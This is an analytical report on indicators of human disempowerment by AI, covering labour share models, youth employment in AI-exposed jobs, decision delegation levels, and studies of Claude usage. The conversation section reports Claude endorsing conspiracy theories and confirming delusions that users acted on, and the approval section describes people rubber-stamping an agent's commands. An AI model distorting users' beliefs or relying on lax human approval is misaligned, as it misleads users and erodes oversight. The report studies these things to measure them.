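Market power is the main alternative explanation. A firm with few competitors can raise its prices further above its costs, which increases profits relative to wages. But large firms can also grow because they use technology better. Platypus Economics describes research by Joachim Hubmer and Pascual Restrepo on manufacturing and retail, which treats technology and the rise of large firms as parts of one process. In their account, automation lets large firms expand, and these firms need less labour for each dollar of sales. The overall labour share then falls even if no firm pays its own workers a smaller part of its income.

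Globalisation can reduce workers' bargaining power even when no factory moves, because employers can threaten to move one. Unions and plentiful jobs increase that power. Econjared sees the recent fall in the labour share as a sign of weak bargaining power, because before 2000 workers could usually push for a larger share when unemployment was low, and this time they have not gained one. In the older cycles in the New York study, the share also rose late in expansions, but the present expansion may not have lasted long enough for a fair comparison.

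AI cannot have caused most of the decline, which began around 2000. DiSalvo and York find that the largest jump in capital's share came in 2020 and 2021, before the public had today's AI tools. Scheid attributes the latest fall partly to AI adoption and higher productivity. The productivity figures support this explanation only modestly. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 2.2% a year since 1947. It did rise faster in the latest quarter, at an annual rate of 4.9%.

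What the decline in the labour share implies about human influence depends on its cause. If workers get less because employers face less competition, some people have lost influence to other people, and competition law or stronger unions might restore it. Those remedies would probably do less if firms no longer need the workers.

### Why AI could lower the share while wages rise

Whether more AI lowers the labour share depends on how easily it substitutes for people. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$: when labour becomes 1% dearer relative to machines, firms raise their ratio of machines to labour by $\sigma$%. In a standard model with a constant elasticity,

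$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma},$$

where $K$ is the quantity of machines, including AI, $L$ is the quantity of human labour and $a$ is a fixed weight. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the exponent is positive, so more machines per worker raise capital's share and lower labour's. If $\sigma$ is below 1, machines become cheap faster than they multiply, and labour's share rises.

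Suppose labour starts with 55% of income and the quantity of machines doubles while the number of workers stays the same:

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Output | Wages | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +29% | +66% | 71% |
| 1 | +37% | +37% | 55% |
| 2 | +41% | +19% | 46% |

Wages rise in every row, even where labour's share falls steeply. The model assumes that machines only add to what workers can use. If AI takes over tasks outright and productivity improves only a little, wages can fall as well.

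Growth can hide a fall in the labour share. Suppose an economy's output rises 10%, from 100 to 110, and total pay rises 4%, from 55 to 57.2. Workers receive 2.2 of the 10 units of growth, so the labour share drops from 55% to 52%. With the same number of workers and stable prices, the average worker is still 4% better off. The share would also drop to 52% if output stayed the same and total pay fell by about 5.5%. The first case is compatible with relative disempowerment, while the second might lead towards the absolute kind, and measuring the labour share alone would not distinguish them.

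New work for people can reverse the decline. In the models of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, automation takes tasks away from people, but technology also creates new tasks in which people have the advantage. In a much simplified version, the economy spends equal amounts on each of 100 tasks, and people do 55 of them, so the labour share is 55%. If AI takes over six of those tasks, the share falls to 49%. If six new human tasks then replace six obsolete automated ones, the share returns to 55%. If the new tasks are added without replacing any, it takes more than 13 of them to restore the share, because each one also increases the total number of tasks.

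The labour share can recover in these models, but they don't show that it is likely to. Earlier technologies created tasks that only people could do, such as programming the machines. An AI system that learns new tasks about as quickly as people do could take over such tasks before many people were hired to do them, and the labour share would not recover.

### What the share leaves out

The labour share does not show who owns the capital. Platypus Economics cites US Treasury estimates that the richest 1% of families receive about a tenth of labour income and over half of capital income, while the bottom 90% receive about three-fifths of labour income and one-fifth of capital income. If 3% of all income moved from labour to capital and those proportions stayed the same, the bottom 90% would lose about 1.2% of all income, and the top 1% would gain at least as much. If families owned equal amounts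 of capital, the same shift would leave income much more evenly divided between them.

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, includes ownership in a model of automation. Firms pay wages only for the tasks that people still do, and the gains from automated tasks go partly to households that own shares. At any given level of automation, how much of the gains those households own affects household income but not the labour share. In the model, automation lowers consumption when ownership is concentrated, people have poor chances of retraining and old equipment loses its value, and raises consumption when ownership is broader and productivity gains are larger. Bayraktar's rough comparison with American data places the economy near the boundary between these two outcomes, though he chose several of the key values as scenarios rather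 than estimating them.

Some commentators object that much of the income outside wages never reaches shareholders. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, calculates that between early 2015 and early 2026 wages and salaries rose by 68%, dividends and interest together by 52%, and profits that companies kept for reinvestment by 168%. These figures usefully correct the claim that owners are pocketing the share of income that workers have lost. They are less reassuring about human influence, because whoever controls retained profits decides what the economy builds next, and shareholders still own the companies that hold them.

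The labour share also leaves out government transfers and votes. If the state paid everyone an income from taxes on AI, the labour share could fall to 20% without anyone going hungry, but the figure would not show whether citizens could still influence the state by voting.

The labour share can also fail to reflect a loss of influence. Two warehouses with identical wage bills can have the same labour share even if staff plan the work in one, while in the other an AI system plans it, assigns each task and monitors how quickly people carry it out. Across a whole economy, the labour share could hold steady if pay shifted to a few thousand AI engineers while most people's bargaining position collapsed.

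The first row of the elasticity table includes a case where the labour share could rise while people lose influence. If AI becomes abundant and very cheap but cannot replace nurses or builders, spending shifts towards human work and the labour share rises. At the same time, AI could be making most decisions about credit, investment and public policy, at a cost too small to show up in national income.

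### An AI share of GDP

One proposed remedy is to measure an "AI share of GDP" directly, alongside the labour and capital shares. National accounts have no such category because they record who receives income, and AI systems receive none. Statisticians would have to decide how much of the income of an AI system's owners and users to attribute to it.

Suppose a law firm replaces clerks who cost $3 million a year with an AI service that costs $1 million. The supplier spends $0.3 million on electricity and $0.3 million on staff, and keeps $0.4 million. The AI share could reasonably include any of these amounts:

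- $0.4 million, the supplier's return on its capital.
- $0.7 million, the supplier's value added, which is its sales less the electricity it buys. This includes its staff's pay, so the AI share would overlap with the labour share.
- $1 million, what the law firm spends on AI.
- $3 million, the cost of the human work that the AI replaced.

The last amount comes closest to measuring how far the economy has stopped depending on people, but it can only be estimated by working out what would have happened otherwise, and that gets harder as fewer firms employ clerks. GDP also doesn't record it consistently. At first the law firm keeps the extra $2 million as profit. If competitors adopt the same service and fees fall, the $2 million disappears from the firm's income and its clients benefit instead, even though the AI does the same work.

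A firm that builds its own AI system buys no AI service, so the system's contribution is not recorded separately from the firm's profits. A Danish bank that rents an American model may hand over much of its lending to AI, while the supplier's value added appears in American GDP. Denmark's AI share would then be low if statisticians counted production and high if they counted use. Building data centres could also raise the figure before their computers are used, because the construction counts towards GDP as investment.

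Falling prices would distort the measure most. If the price of AI services dropped by 90% and firms used five times as much, spending on AI would halve. An AI share based on spending would then fall even as AI's role expanded rapidly. Statisticians could count tasks or computing power instead, but the result would not be a share of GDP.

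## Hiring and employment in jobs exposed to AI

The labour share and total employment both cover all workers, so neither would change much if employers stopped hiring one kind of worker. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyses payroll records in which people aged 22 to 25 are under 10% of workers. In November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, about 57% of this age group worked in occupations with high AI exposure, meaning that AI could do much of the work or that people were already using it to do so. Losing a fifth of those jobs would lower total employment by only about 1%, which a year of ordinary growth would hide. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab therefore tracks employment by occupation and experience, hoping to see changes in some groups before they appear in the whole economy.

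### How researchers score exposure

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, an American government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues (2024), in *GPTs are GPTs*, had GPT-4 rate every task. A task counts as directly exposed if a language model alone could halve the time it takes a person, at the same quality, and as indirectly exposed if that would also require software built around the model. An occupation's score is then

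$$\beta = (\text{share of tasks directly exposed}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{share indirectly exposed}).$$

A bookkeeper with ten tasks, four directly and four indirectly exposed, would score 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The score measures how much time AI could save, not how many jobs it will remove. If lower prices lead more small firms to buy bookkeeping, employment of bookkeepers could rise. The ratings also date from 2023, so their ranking of occupations may not match what AI can do in 2026.

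Other scores use records of how people use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index counts how often conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, concern each task, and separates "automative" use, which replaces a person's work, from "augmentative" use, which supports it. These records cover only one company's customers, and Claude itself classifies the conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results with five other measures, so their main finding does not depend on one set of ratings.

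### The comparison step by step

The study sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and follows workers aged 22 to 25. Its main result comes from a difference-in-differences comparison, which compares the change in more exposed jobs after AI arrived with the change in less exposed ones.

1. In the two most exposed groups, employment fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, from 100 to 89.
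2. In the three least exposed groups it grew by about 10%, from 100 to 110.
3. The difference between the two changes is −11 − 10 = −21 percentage points.
4. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would also stand at 110. They stand at 89, which is 19% lower.

The 19% measures an effect of AI only if both kinds of job would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can test this for the years after 2022, but the two groups did not move together in earlier years. In a longer series, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because office work survived the pandemic better. They have since lost about 30 points, of which 13 reversed the earlier gain.

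Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that exposed jobs were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years. This is good evidence against the view that the whole decline is a return to normal. The assumption is still in doubt, however, because two groups that the pandemic affected so differently may also respond differently to later events.

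The method can also count some losses twice. For example, if two groups start with 100 jobs each and five young people become electricians instead of programmers, the groups end at 95 and 105. The gap is 10 points, although only five programming jobs have gone.

Interest rates, taxes and weak demand should affect a 45-year-old accountant as well as a 23-year-old one, but employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Any explanation other than AI has to account for why only younger workers were hurt.

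### What the payroll records show

The records come from ADP, a payroll company, and cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that appear in the data throughout January 2021 to June 2026. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, and the November version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported 16%. Both figures adjust for shocks to individual firms. The 19% figure does not, so the difference between 16% and 19% is not a trend. Without the adjustment, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that the firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

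Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% from November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so the records show no general loss of jobs. The gap among young workers arose because employers hired fewer of them into exposed jobs, even though young workers left or lost those jobs less often than before. Base pay hardly diverged.

Two further patterns are harder to explain without AI. The losses are mainly in occupations where people use Claude to replace work, not in those where they use it to support work. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs also fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most, but those states may differ in other ways, such as how much they depend on technology firms.

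Job advertisements show a similar pattern by seniority. Revelio Labs' *AI drives a wedge between junior and senior hiring* (2025) associates a 10-point rise in exposure with 11% lower demand for entry-level roles and 7% higher demand for other roles. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that some recent graduates, especially in computer science, face conditions as hard as those in a major recession.

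Education is the biggest difficulty in attributing the gap to AI. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and once Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for this, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18% to 9%. If they also allow for interest rates and remote work, it is 8%, with a margin of error from a loss of about 19% to a gain of about 3%. Allowing for education may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach. It may also remove the effect of a separate problem, such as the damage the pandemic did to students' learning, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

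A decline in young people's office jobs looks well established, but its size across the whole economy is less certain. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the payroll records, but only 2.2 points, and not statistically significant, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources give similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey.

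### Studies that find stability

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, asks a broader question: is the mix of occupations changing unusually fast? It uses a dissimilarity index, which in its standard form is

$$D_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_{i,t} - p_{i,0}|,$$

where $p_{i,t}$ is the share of workers in occupation $i$ in month $t$ and $p_{i,0}$ is its share at the start. If an economy with two equally large occupations moves to 45% and 55%, the index is 5%, the fraction of workers who would have to switch back to restore the old mix.

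Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had begun before AI spread at work. AI exposure scores had no visible relation to changes in employment or unemployment. In an article for Brookings, the researchers described the labor market as broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A later update, described in Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, again found no such relation. It also found that the occupational mix was changing much as it did when computers and the internet spread.

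This is strong evidence against mass displacement but weak evidence about young workers. The shortfall of young workers in the ADP records amounts to about 1% of all jobs, so it would move Yale's index by about a percentage point at most. The index also relies on a monthly household survey with few young people in any one occupation. Chandar, who used that survey for an earlier paper, told Thompson in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that the payroll data allow much more precision. Friedman objects more generally that work can change a great deal while job categories stay the same. For example, a paralegal who now checks AI drafts all day is still classified as a paralegal.

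Several papers from 2026 challenge the AI explanation. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, call it flawed and dispute its timing. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues, in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, document a decline in exposed jobs before that release. Lambert and Schindler, in *The Broken Ladder*, find that much of the link between exposure and weak junior hiring disappears once they account for remote work, which may make beginners harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with the ADP data and still found the link. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements rather than ADP data.

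### Telling the rival explanations apart

Each rival explanation predicts something that AI does not. The last column gives what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

| Explanation | Pattern that would favour it over AI | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Losses follow sensitivity to rates, at all ages, and fade as rates fall | Adjusting for rate sensitivity leaves the gap at 18%; it kept widening after rates peaked |
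| Pandemic over-hiring | Exposed jobs return to their old position and stop falling | They were back by late 2022 and kept falling |
| Tax treatment of research | Only software and research-heavy firms cut back | The gap remains without computer occupations or technology firms |
| Offshoring | Losses only in work people can do remotely, with matching growth abroad | The gap also appears in jobs people cannot do from home |
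| A general hiring slump | The gap closes when hiring revives | Hiring has stayed low, so this is untested |

The evidence on interest rates is weaker than it looks, because the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. It may miss how higher rates affected consultancies or software firms. From 2022, a tax rule also stopped American firms from deducting research and software costs in the year they paid them. This could explain the fall in programming jobs, but not the fall in receptionist jobs. Offshoring is difficult to rule out with American payroll data alone, because it doesn't include people hired in Bangalore or Manila.

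A general hiring slump is the hardest alternative explanation to dismiss. Rodgers and Kassens, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describe a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which people who already have jobs keep them and newcomers struggle to find them. Occupations exposed to AI often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze would hit that age group hardest even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that need no degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds. A strong recovery in hiring would test the two explanations better than either argument does.

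### How the trend decides the number of missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that promotes retraining, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, cite its finding that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005–19 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people whom employers never hired. Its researchers say that AI may not explain the whole gap, and mention interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US's partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, so some of them sell AI.

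Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, gets twice as many. He is the institute's chief economist, and he extends the growth of 2015–19, which was 1.9% a year, for finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. His figures imply about 33.4 million jobs in these industries at the end of 2019 and 34.5 million in early 2026. The same data give very different shortfalls if the assumed growth rate changes:

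| Assumed growth per year after 2019 | Jobs "missing" in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1.9% | 3.0 million |
| 1.5% | 2.1 million |
| 1.0% | 1.0 million |
| 0.5% | none |

Levanon used only years of economic expansion, whereas 2005–19 includes the deep recession of 2007–09. That probably explains part of the difference between his estimate and the institute's, though the two also seem to count different jobs. Neither period is obviously the right one to use. A trend line also assumes that enough people would have been available to fill the jobs, which depends on retirement and immigration.

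Levanon argues that over-hiring cannot explain the gap, because these industries had only just returned to their trend in late 2022. But if the sustainable trend was lower than 1.9%, returning to the old trend was itself over-hiring. He also notes that the information sector, the closest to "tech", accounts for less than a tenth of the gap. But official statistics count firms that design computer systems under professional services, so technology's share of the gap is probably larger.

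The fall of 700,000 is the more solid finding because it doesn't depend on a trend line. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that these industries normally add jobs outside recessions. It also notes that the decline started long before AI was capable enough to threaten so many jobs, so AI is unlikely to have caused all of it.

### Why layoff counts say little

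Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The total averages about 5,000 a month and is less than a seventh of the institute's estimate of missing jobs.

Companies choose which reason to give for job cuts. A firm that has lost customers may prefer to tell investors that it is automating, which critics call "AI washing", while a firm that is automating may give another reason to avoid a backlash. When Amazon cut jobs during a push into AI, it said that it wanted less bureaucracy, as Fortune (2026) reported. Outsiders had little way to check this explanation. The count of job cuts attributed to AI could therefore double or halve just because companies had become more or less willing to cite AI.

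A job that a firm never creates leaves no record. If two people leave a ten-person claims department each year, and the manager replaces nobody for two years because AI handles the extra work, the department shrinks to six without the firm laying anyone off or explaining the change. This resembles the small, reasonable steps of gradual disempowerment much more than a mass redundancy does, so hiring rates are a better indicator than layoffs.

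In November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr judged that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers. The payroll records are consistent with that judgement if displacement means losing an existing job. Exposed graduates in California may be an exception, as Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among them.

### What lost jobs would mean for influence

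Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser whom Irwin and Brown quote, writes that "tighter job markets give workers options". A junior accountant with only one offer probably can't turn down an employer who monitors every keystroke. So a lasting fall in hiring would be evidence that one group is losing the bargaining power that implicit alignment depends on. Starting salaries for young people in exposed jobs have kept up with those in other jobs, so there is no sign of such a loss in pay yet. That is only mildly reassuring, because employers often adjust pay slowly and the ADP figures leave out bonuses and shares.

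Job losses could also occur without a loss of human influence. Farming in rich countries now employs a tiny fraction of the people it once did, but farmers have kept political influence far out of proportion to their numbers. If young people who would have been clerks become nurses, employers need them as much as ever, and a nurses' strike may well be more effective than a clerks' strike.

Full employment could also hide a loss of workers' influence. Sperling wants governments to spend some of the gains from AI on creating jobs in care, education and public services. Unemployment might then stay at 4% for decades, but many of those jobs would exist because the state chose to fund them. Workers in such jobs would have less bargaining power than low unemployment usually implies, because their employer could do without them.

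Junior jobs also train the people who later make decisions. Heck told a US Senate committee that AI can reduce the number of "gateway" jobs, which lead to better-paid work, and how much people learn in them. He thinks the effect on learning may matter more. BHEF's *AI's Impact on Early Talent* cites a Burning Glass estimate that 18 million Americans work in roles, such as legal associate and project manager, where routine early work has trained people for later judgement. According to PwC research described in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), employers now ask for more senior skills in entry-level roles.

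A 19% smaller intake need not cause a shortage of decision-makers. A bank that hires 81 trainees instead of 100 can still find ten future managers among them, and AI may teach those 81 faster. A more serious problem would be if the bank's managers in 2040 had never assessed a loan themselves and could not tell when the AI system was wrong. Headcounts would not show this. Researchers could come closer to measuring it by following the trainees of 2026 through their careers and periodically testing whether they can spot a bad recommendation.

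## How many decisions people and firms hand to AI

A bank could keep its staff and its wage bill while an AI system took over the choice of who gets a loan. Employment figures and the labour share would not show this change. People have influence when their wishes change what happens, and this mostly happens through decisions. Delegation is therefore a more direct indicator of influence than income, which mainly shows whether others still need a person's work or property. It is still an imperfect indicator, because people can hand over a decision and get exactly what they wanted.

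### Five levels of delegation

A single count of "decisions made with AI" would mix very different arrangements. The scale below uses a shop's milk orders as an example.

| Level | What the AI system does | If the manager does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Reports that milk is running low | No order |
| Recommends | Suggests ordering 200 litres | No order |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the order and sends it when the manager clicks | No order |
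| Acts unless stopped | Sends the order at 6 p.m. unless the manager cancels it | The order goes out |
| Acts alone | Sends the order without telling the manager | The order goes out |

The largest step is from acting after approval to acting unless stopped, because the system then goes ahead even if the manager is too busy or inattentive to respond. The system can also influence the result at lower levels. If it lists three suppliers out of forty, the manager chooses only among those three. The scale doesn't measure how much is at stake, so a useful count would record what each decision is about as well as its level.

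### When approval becomes a formality

The best data on whether people still check what they approve come from programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users still read the requests.

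Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than they would at work. But this can't easily explain why the rate fell within sessions, since the stakes were low from the start. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check.

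Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. Many users had already stopped approving each step, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. A supplier's choice of default can therefore lead many people to delegate more at once, without any of them deciding to.

Three kinds of record would help to show whether approval still means anything:

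- **Override rates**, the share of AI proposals that people reject or change. A low rate is hard to interpret without a test with planted errors, but it is a bad sign if the system gets worse and the rate does not rise.
- **Review time.** A loan officer who approves 240 applications in an eight-hour day spends two minutes on each. If a file takes ten minutes to read, she is not reading them. Long review times prove less, because she may have gone to lunch with a file open.
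- **Reversals**, meaning how often people undo a decision afterwards, how long that takes and whether it still helps. A bank that overturns a mortgage refusal after six months may be too late for the applicant to buy the house.

People who approve fewer of an AI agent's actions may still be supervising it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic suggests that they switch from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the interruption rate overstates how often people overrule the agent. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%,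 was to supply missing context or a correction, and 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The same study examined nearly a million actions by agents that other organisations had built on Claude. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. Claude classified each action in isolation, so it could have missed a person who reviewed the work later, and it could not tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

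### What surveys of firms count

Official statistics on firms record whether they use AI, not how many decisions they hand to it. In its regular business survey, the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms said yes between December 2025 and early May 2026. TechInformed reports a Bureau of Economic Analysis figure of just over 21% for the second quarter.

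Other ways of counting give larger numbers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32% when it weighted firms by number of employees, because larger firms use AI more. In survey data up to August 2026 on Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard, the rate rises from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. The weighted figure counts all of a firm's employees even if only one department uses AI, so it doesn't measure the share of workers who use it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a different survey, of individuals, in which about 41% said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some of them may use it without their employer's knowledge.

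The census question has also changed. Until November 2025 it covered the use of AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has covered use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could have switched its answer from no to yes without changing how it used AI. Allen finds that adoption rose by 68% in the year before the change, so some of the growth is real, but a chart that joins the two series would exaggerate it.

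A bakery that wrote one leaflet with a chatbot and an insurer whose AI system settles claims on its own each count as one firm using AI. The figure could therefore double while firms handed hardly any more decisions to AI. It could also miss a large increase in delegation, because an insurer that has already answered yes is counted the same however many more decisions it hands over. A better survey would cover particular decisions, such as hiring, pricing and lending, and record which of the five levels applies to each and how often staff changed the outcome last month.

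### Automation and augmentation

Usage records come closer to showing who does what. The Anthropic Economic Index separates automation, where AI does the task, from augmentation, where it helps a person do it. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classified 77% of uses by businesses that connect their own software to Claude as automation, against about 50% on its Claude.ai chat service. In the January 2026 edition, automation still dominated the business uses, but augmentation had risen to just over half of Claude.ai conversations, so chat users were not steadily handing over more of their tasks.

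People and firms may delegate very little judgement when they automate a task. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) separately rated, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decides for itself. Translations and calculations scored low because the request largely fixes the answer, while websites, games and presentations scored high. A firm that automated all its translation would therefore look heavily automated even though it had handed over few decisions.

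The June edition also compared Claude Code with Anthropic's chat products. Claude had on average 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code, and about two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of task. For example, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. The gap was still 0.26 points when both products ran the same class of model. How much people delegate therefore seems to depend on the product's design as well as the model's abilities, so a count of delegated decisions could rise because users switched products.

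Outside researchers have begun to check such findings. Anthropic (2026) let three research groups study its usage data with their own questions, and could review their conclusions only for accuracy, privacy, misuse and confidential information. A Stanford University group studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In more than half, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. But people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted what Claude produced. Claude sorted the conversations into categories, and nobody could read the originals to correct its mistakes.

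Even a perfect split between automation and augmentation would not show who gains, which in Bayraktar's model also depends on ownership and retraining.

### AI research that AI leads

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its own research AI directs. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the February share at under 1% and said that people supervised the work.

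This is a striking rise in a field that affects what later AI systems can do. However, Anthropic's own models made this measurement by rating the company's work. If the models use too loose a standard for what counts as leading, the measured level will be too high, and if newer models use a looser standard than older ones, the trend will be too steep. Having people rate a random sample of the same projects, without knowing the models' scores, would help with both problems.

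The share can also rise while people lead as many projects as before. Suppose researchers lead 100 projects and Claude leads none. Six months later, the researchers still lead their 100, and Claude leads 35 small experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Claude's share is now 35 out of 135, or 26%. If Claude had instead taken over 26 of the original 100 projects, its share would be the same, but people would lead only 74. An estimate therefore needs to include the number of projects people lead as well as the percentage.

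### Purchases by AI agents

Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking how much AI systems spend without human supervision. Consumer agents can now buy things through accounts that their users connect, but there seems to be no public figure for how much they spend without approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* provides the nearest evidence. It scored one group of actions, trading cryptocurrency for profit, at 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, but Anthropic could not tell whether anyone had executed the trades. Finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent of agents' actions.

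Current payment records would not fill the gap. If an agent pays with its user's card, the bank may see an ordinary purchase. Banks or shops would have to record whether a person approved each payment, approved a monthly budget or only connected the account. They would also need to separate the agent's choices from older kinds of automatic payment. A customer who pays for electricity by direct debit doesn't approve each monthly payment, but did choose the supplier. If an agent changes supplier whenever it finds a better tariff, the payments look the same even though the agent now chooses the supplier.

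Even with good records, spending alone would be a poor measure of how much an AI decides. An agent that orders $400 of groceries a month from a fixed list decides less than one that picks a $50 insurance policy. Tracking refunds and cancellations would help, because they show how often people disagree with a purchase after seeing it.

### Disempowerment in conversations with AI

For individuals, the most detailed evidence is in *Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues published in January 2026. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential:

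- **Reality distortion potential**, where a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgement distortion potential**, where the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong, for instance whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion potential**, where the user hands over actions that express personal values. Some users asked for romantic messages word for word and seemed to send them unchanged.

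*Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the study, gives the rates of severe cases as about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. At the first rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

The averages also depend on what people use Claude for. About 40% of conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If programmers doubled their use, the overall rate would fall even if people's personal conversations stayed the same.

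Because a conversation can have the potential to distort a user's judgement without doing so, Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. They found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, and found none for value judgements. Some users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and others had sent messages Claude wrote and regretted it at once. The true rates are probably higher, because the study examined each conversation separately, and someone who regrets a decision a month later may never tell the AI. The results also cover only one company's product, and other assistants may behave differently and attract different users. The AI ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale in over 95% of test cases, but an error of one level can still mean confusing "moderate" with "severe".

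To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues had to use a different sample, over 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. A shift towards riskier subjects cannot explain all of the rise, because the rates also rose within those subjects. But the people who leave ratings, or the conversations they choose to rate, may have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 have disempowerment potential and 300 are complaints about simple errors. If better models cut the complaints to 100, the total falls to 800 and the same 50 conversations make up 6.25% of it instead of 5%. The timing also roughly matches the release of new Claude models, though the rise was more gradual than a release alone would produce. The trend is a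 reason to keep measuring, but it is only weak evidence that conversations in general had become more disempowering.

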